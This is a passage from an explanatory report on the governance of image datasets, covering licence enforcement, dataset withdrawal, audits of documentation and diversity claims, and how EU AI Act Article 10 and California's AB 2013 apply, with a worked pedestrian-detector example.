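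MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories with models trained on it, and only three had kept that restriction. Creators can close part of this loophole by stating that the terms also cover trained models and altered versions. They should also require users who lose access to delete the data, which MegaFace's terms did not. Someone still has to find violations and act on them, and few research groups have the money to sue a large company. Regulators can do more. Harvey describes a 2021 settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with its customers' photos. However, that case was about misleading customers, not breaking a dataset's terms.

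**Required tests.** Creators can publish a test set for the groups that the training data lack, and require users to report a score for each group. A conference or customer can then reject work that lacks these scores. The scores could reveal gaps in the data, but requiring them doesn't prevent harmful uses, since a surveillance system may pass every test. Companies may also overstate what a score shows when they advertise it. In 2019, the makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild warned against using it to conclude that a system was suitable for any commercial purpose. Peng and colleagues still found four commercial systems advertised with their results on it.

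The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC withdrew them in April 2019. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers citing them, Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020, including uses of derivatives. Across all the citing papers, this suggests more than 600 uses that year. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports four projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 found earlier. This drop is weak evidence that use declined, because the two teams searched in different ways.

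Withdrawing a dataset also makes it harder to study. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION-400M, argues that closing a dataset after criticism is often a step backwards, because researchers lose access while the underlying problems remain. This is a good reason to let approved auditors keep using a withdrawn dataset, but not a reason to leave it open to everyone.

Creators can make a withdrawal more effective by explaining it. MS-Celeb-1M's website ended up with only filler text, and DukeMTMC's stopped loading, so users had no official page where they could learn why the data had been withdrawn or that they should stop using it. A withdrawn dataset's page should stay online and list the reason, the date, known derivatives and a suggested replacement.

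Withdrawing a dataset also works better when datasets derived from it link to the original photos instead of copying them. DiveFace, a set of about 140,000 faces labelled by gender and ethnic group, was a list of files in MegaFace. After MegaFace went offline, anyone who didn't already have its photos could download DiveFace's list but not the faces.

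## Checking a dataset's documentation and what the law requires of it

A dataset's creators usually want people to use it, so someone else should check what they write about its scope. A reviewer, customer or new user can do this in four steps:

1. Check that the statement covers everything a reader needs, from the target population to changes since release.
2. Check that each claim comes with evidence, such as a count, a sampling method or a link to results.
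3. Check that each percentage has a denominator, and that words such as "scarce" and "representative" have a named baseline.
4. Label a new random sample of the images and compare the results with the statement.

For the first two steps, an auditor can borrow the scoring method in *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025), a set of 143 questions about dataset documentation. Each question has four possible answers: not applicable, no, yes, and yes with evidence or justification. The sentence "our photos come from many countries" would count as a yes, and a table of the number of photos from each country would count as a yes with evidence. Either answer shows only that the document covers the topic, so the auditor still has to judge whether the evidence is any good.

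The steps can give different results for the same claim. An auditor could apply them to the claim by Yahoo's researchers that YFCC100M was "representative of real-world photography".

| Step | What the auditor would find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The researchers explain how they chose the items but name no missing groups | Partly met |
| Evidence | They compared countries, cameras, dates and content with another 100 million Flickr items | Met |
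| Baseline | The comparison is with Flickr, but the claim is about photography in general | Not met |
| Independent measurement | The *REVISE* tool later found very few images from Africa for its population | Casts doubt on the claim |

An auditor who stopped after the second step would probably have accepted the claim, because the evidence is real and the numbers are large.

### Comparing a stated gap with a new sample

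Suppose a statement reports 12 charcoal stoves in a random sample of 3,000 photos (0.4%), and an auditor finds 12 in a new sample of 1,000 (1.2%). The auditor labelled a quarter of the 4,000 photos. If the true share was the same for both samples, each of the 24 stoves had a one-in-four chance of being in the auditor's sample, so the auditor should have found about six. The chance of finding 12 or more is

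P = Σ C(24, k) × (1/4)^k × (3/4)^(24 − k), for k from 12 to 24, or about 0.7%

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The creators may have been careless, but they may also have used a narrower definition of a charcoal stove or counted an earlier version of the dataset. The auditor should ask for their labelling instructions before calling the statement wrong. If 30% of the target households cook on charcoal, charcoal stoves are very scarce in the dataset by either count, so the disagreement may not matter much.

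An auditor should also count a few things that the statement doesn't mention, chosen for their relevance to the intended use. Checking only the listed gaps can show that the list is accurate but not that it is complete.

Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, similarly audited SA-1B, a set of 11 million photos for training models to outline objects. They thought SA-1B's makers could have defined diversity more specifically, but praised them for stating clearly how they measured it. The makers measured geographic diversity by the country where each photo was taken and that country's income level. However, software worked out the country from place names in the captions, and it could confuse the US state of Georgia with the country. The makers published a breakdown by country, which doesn't show whether the objects look different from one region to another. They also didn't publish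 their instructions to the photographers, so readers can't tell whether the variety of objects came from careful planning or just from the number of photos.

Zhao and colleagues recommend two further tests. In the first, creators collect images again with the same method and check whether the new images are as varied as the old ones. For a Flickr dataset, this would mean repeating the same searches. A different result could mean that the method is unreliable or that Flickr has changed. In the second test, a team trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another whose creators claim the same kind of diversity. If the model does about as well on the second dataset as on unseen images from the first, the two are probably similar. This doesn't show that they are diverse, since two Flickr datasets with the same gaps could also pass.

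### What audits of documentation have found

Zhao and colleagues also reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their creators had presented as diverse in papers published up to September 2022. Only 52.9% explained why the data needed to be diverse. That is easier than defining "diverse", and the researchers don't report how many papers gave a definition. Even claims that sounded precise varied in meaning. Several datasets claimed diverse weather, but one sorted it into nine categories and another into three.

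Of 21 datasets that their creators recorded in the real world, 13 lacked information about where and when the recording took place or who collected the data. Of the 135 papers, 74.8% didn't discuss the limitations of their method.

When creators did test their datasets, in 48.5% of cases they reported how well a model performed. A high score doesn't show that the data are diverse. For example, an early dataset of questions about pictures contained many that began "Do you see a …", and the answer was usually yes, so a model could score well on those questions without using the pictures.

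*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that papers still don't always make clear which definition of diversity they use.

Papers may include details that people never see when they download the data. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first published in 2023) therefore examines the download pages. It covers 25 popular datasets from each of four repositories (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository) and records whether each page contains certain information.

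| Information on the download page | Share of the 100 datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the data | 95% |
| Number of items | 90% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| When they collected the data | 19% |
| Harmful content or biases | 3% |
| Uses that are not recommended | 2% |

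Creators were about 30 times as likely to recommend a use as to advise against one. Two datasets, both on Hugging Face, came with advice against a use. None of the 100 pages listed corrections or explained what happens to older versions of the data.

These figures describe the repositories of a few years ago. None of the OpenML and UC Irvine datasets had changed since the start of 2021, and Hugging Face had not yet added many image datasets. The researchers checked only whether information was present, so some of the information they counted may have been wrong. They also looked only at each dataset's download page, and the dataset's paper may contain warnings that the page lacks.

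Repositories' forms seem to strongly affect what gets documented. Links to papers or systems that use the data appeared for 92% of the Hugging Face datasets and all of the UC Irvine ones, but for none on Kaggle or OpenML. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to whether the repository has a field for the information. This supports requirements like the one NeurIPS introduced in 2026.

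*TEDI*, a more recent audit by Hutiri and colleagues, examined the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices, many of them video collections. It grouped its questions into categories, such as consent and representation, and gave a dataset credit for a category if the documentation answered at least one of that category's questions.

Even with this generous scoring, the results depended heavily on how creators had obtained the data. The representation category includes questions about population statistics and coverage of groups. More than half of the datasets recorded directly from known participants got credit in this category, as did just under half of the crowdsourced ones. Documentation for datasets scraped from the web had almost nothing on any ethical category except ownership and licensing. Flickr datasets are most like the scraped ones, although the audit didn't cover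 photo-only collections.

Most datasets got credit for provenance, the category that includes limits on use. But that category has about a dozen questions, and a document would have got credit for naming only its authors. The audit therefore can't show whether the 2% figure for unsuitable uses has improved.

### Whether documentation changes what people do

There is little direct evidence on whether better documentation changes which datasets people choose or how they use them. In a small experiment published in 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while working with it. The 11 who also had a datasheet consulted it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. This is encouraging, but the engineers did not have to delay a product because of the problems they noticed, which would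 be harder.

Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, studied whether engineers could use the information in such documents. They reviewed more than 1,200 sentences from ten datasheets and ten model cards (similar documents for trained models), marked those that could help specify what a system should do or where its limits are, and tried to rewrite them as formal requirements. The documents contained a significant amount of usable information, but they were also repetitive and uneven in detail.

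The researchers looked for good examples by searching for papers that cite the original templates, so typical documentation probably contains less. They also did the rewriting themselves and didn't observe whether engineers would do it at work.

Some of the evidence on warnings is discouraging. MS-Celeb-1M was restricted to non-commercial research, but most of the online repositories with models trained on it dropped that restriction. The people who ran the repositories may never have seen it.

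A better test would give teams the same task and choice of datasets, but show half the teams a full scope statement and the rest only the usual download page. Researchers could then compare which dataset each team picked and whether the team tested its model on the groups missing from that dataset. Until someone runs such a test, the stronger argument for documentation is that it lets a careful user or a regulator check a dataset, because it is uncertain whether documentation makes other users more careful.

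### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets detailed legal requirements for the data behind high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, including some in biometrics, employment and education. They also include AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I.

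Article 10 is not yet in effect. It was due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to December 2, 2027. The date for Annex I products is now August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

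The same regulation moved machinery to separate rules, which the Commission must align with the Act's requirements by August 2028. Article 10 would therefore not apply directly to a delivery robot that counts as machinery.

The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and as complete and error-free as possible. They must also have suitable statistical properties, including for the people on whom the system is intended to be used. The provider (the company that develops the system) can combine several datasets to meet these conditions.

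A short summary above the legal text leaves out the qualifications and says that data must be representative and free of errors. No photo dataset could meet that standard. The summary isn't legally binding, so a company should work from the full text.

Under Article 10, the data must also take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. A model for Finnish streets, for example, probably needs photos of snow, but it doesn't need photos from every continent.

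Article 10 requires providers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a list of who and what is missing, but it covers only gaps that prevent compliance, and the provider makes the first judgement about which ones do. Article 10 also doesn't require the provider to publish its findings.

They should still appear in the technical documentation, which is for regulators and the bodies that assess products. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, this documentation must include, where relevant, datasheets describing the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics. The aai-institute's *Data documentation*, a guide to complying with the Act, states that organisations using a high-risk system should also receive appropriate information about its data. Small companies can give the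 technical details in simplified form.

These duties fall on the provider of the high-risk system, not on whoever made the dataset. A university that publishes photos for research doesn't have to write an Annex IV datasheet just because a company might later train a high-risk system on them.

Article 10 doesn't define "sufficiently representative". The phrase could mean reflection (each group's share of the data matches its share of the population) or coverage (the data has enough examples of each group to be usable). Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could settle this, because the Act presumes that a system that follows them complies. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of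 the standards, on quality management. A company preparing for 2027 therefore has to choose its own meaning of "representative" and defend it.

### Public summaries of training data in the EU and California

Other rules require companies to tell the public about their training data, but these rules are mainly about what the data include.

Since August 2, 2025, the EU has required providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. One aim is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* cites the AI Act's explanation that the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed. For example, a provider could list the main databases and archives and describe its other sources in prose.

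A photographer could learn from a summary of this kind that a model's developers used YFCC100M, but unless the provider chose to add more detail, a user in Freetown would not be able to check whether the training data included photos of kitchens like theirs.

California's AB 2013, which became law in 2024, covers generative AI systems that the public in California can use. It required developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets by January 1, 2026. Among other things, the summary has to state the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, the period in which the data were collected, and whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information. The law exempts a few systems, such as those whose only purpose is security or operating aircraft.

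| Rule | Systems covered | Must the developer state who or what is missing? | Meaning of "representative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | It must identify gaps that prevent compliance, but needn't publish them | Required but undefined |
| EU training summary | General-purpose models, since August 2025 | No general duty to list absences | No requirement to be representative |
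| California's AB 2013 | Generative AI, since January 2026 | No | No requirement to be representative |

The collection dates in the California summary could reveal some gaps. If a company collected all its photos before 2015, for example, readers can infer that newer things are missing. But the law allows developers to give the number of data points in general ranges and doesn't require counts by country or group, so most gaps would remain hidden.

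### A pedestrian detector trained on Flickr photos

Suppose a firm makes a camera system that keeps the traffic light red for cars while anyone is still on a crossing. Annex III includes safety components used in managing road traffic, so the system would be high-risk. The firm has trained its detector on 40,000 street photos from YFCC100M, all licensed for commercial use, and wants to sell the system to cities in Portugal and Finland.

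| What the firm must show under Article 10 | What YFCC100M's documentation supplies | What the firm has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The data's origin, and the original purpose of any personal data | Flickr as the source, and each photo's uploader, date and licence | Why people posted the photos, as far as it can tell |
| How it prepared the data | Yahoo's selection rules | Its own filters, labels and checks |
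| What it assumes the data represent | A claim about "real-world photography" | An argument that these photos are relevant to people on crossings |
| Whether it has enough suitable data | Tags and geotags, for the photos that have them | Counts of pedestrians by light, weather and camera angle |
| Possible biases, and what it did about them | Nothing on how often a detector misses each group | Miss rates for children, wheelchair users and others |
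| Gaps that prevent compliance | No list of missing groups | A list based on its own counts, with a plan for each gap |
| The setting in which cities will use the system | Coordinates for about half of the items | Images from crossings in both countries |

The dataset's documentation can supply most of the data's history but very little of the evidence that the system will work. A good coverage statement would save the firm time, for instance by warning that nobody has counted the disabled people in the photos, but the firm would still have to count them.

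The setting is probably the biggest problem. Flickr members mostly hold their cameras at eye level and photograph what they like. The firm's camera will point down from a pole at night, in rain and, in Finland, in snow. Choosing only Flickr photos from Portugal and Finland would not correct this difference in view. Because the Act allows combined datasets, the firm can keep the Flickr photos and add its own images from crossings.

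The lack of a definition for "representative" also matters for the firm's tests. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a test set of 5,000 pedestrians that matches this share has 50 wheelchair users. Even if the detector finds all 50, its true miss rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as about 6% by the 3/n rule. Yet a detector that missed 6% of wheelchair users and nobody else would have an overall miss rate of only 0.06%.

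A test set with 600 wheelchair users could bring the limit down to 0.5%, but it would no longer match the mix of people on the street. The firm could call either set "sufficiently representative". The set with 600 wheelchair users is safer and easier to defend, because Article 10 refers to the groups the system will be used on. The firm can still report an overall miss rate by weighting each group by its real share of people on the street.

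Labels that reveal someone's disability, such as those marking wheelchair users, may count as health data, which EU law protects more strictly than most personal data. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The firm must restrict access to the data, may not share them with other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. These conditions could make it hard to send the photos to crowd workers for labelling. The firm should be able to keep totals and miss rates that don't identify anyone, and it will need them as evidence.

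The firm may get little help from the dataset's creators. The Act requires companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information they will provide, but it exempts most suppliers that offer these to the public under a free and open-source licence. It is also unclear whether a dataset counts as a component. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so if the firm builds its detector on one, it can ask the model's developer for the information it needs to comply, even if the model is free and open-source.
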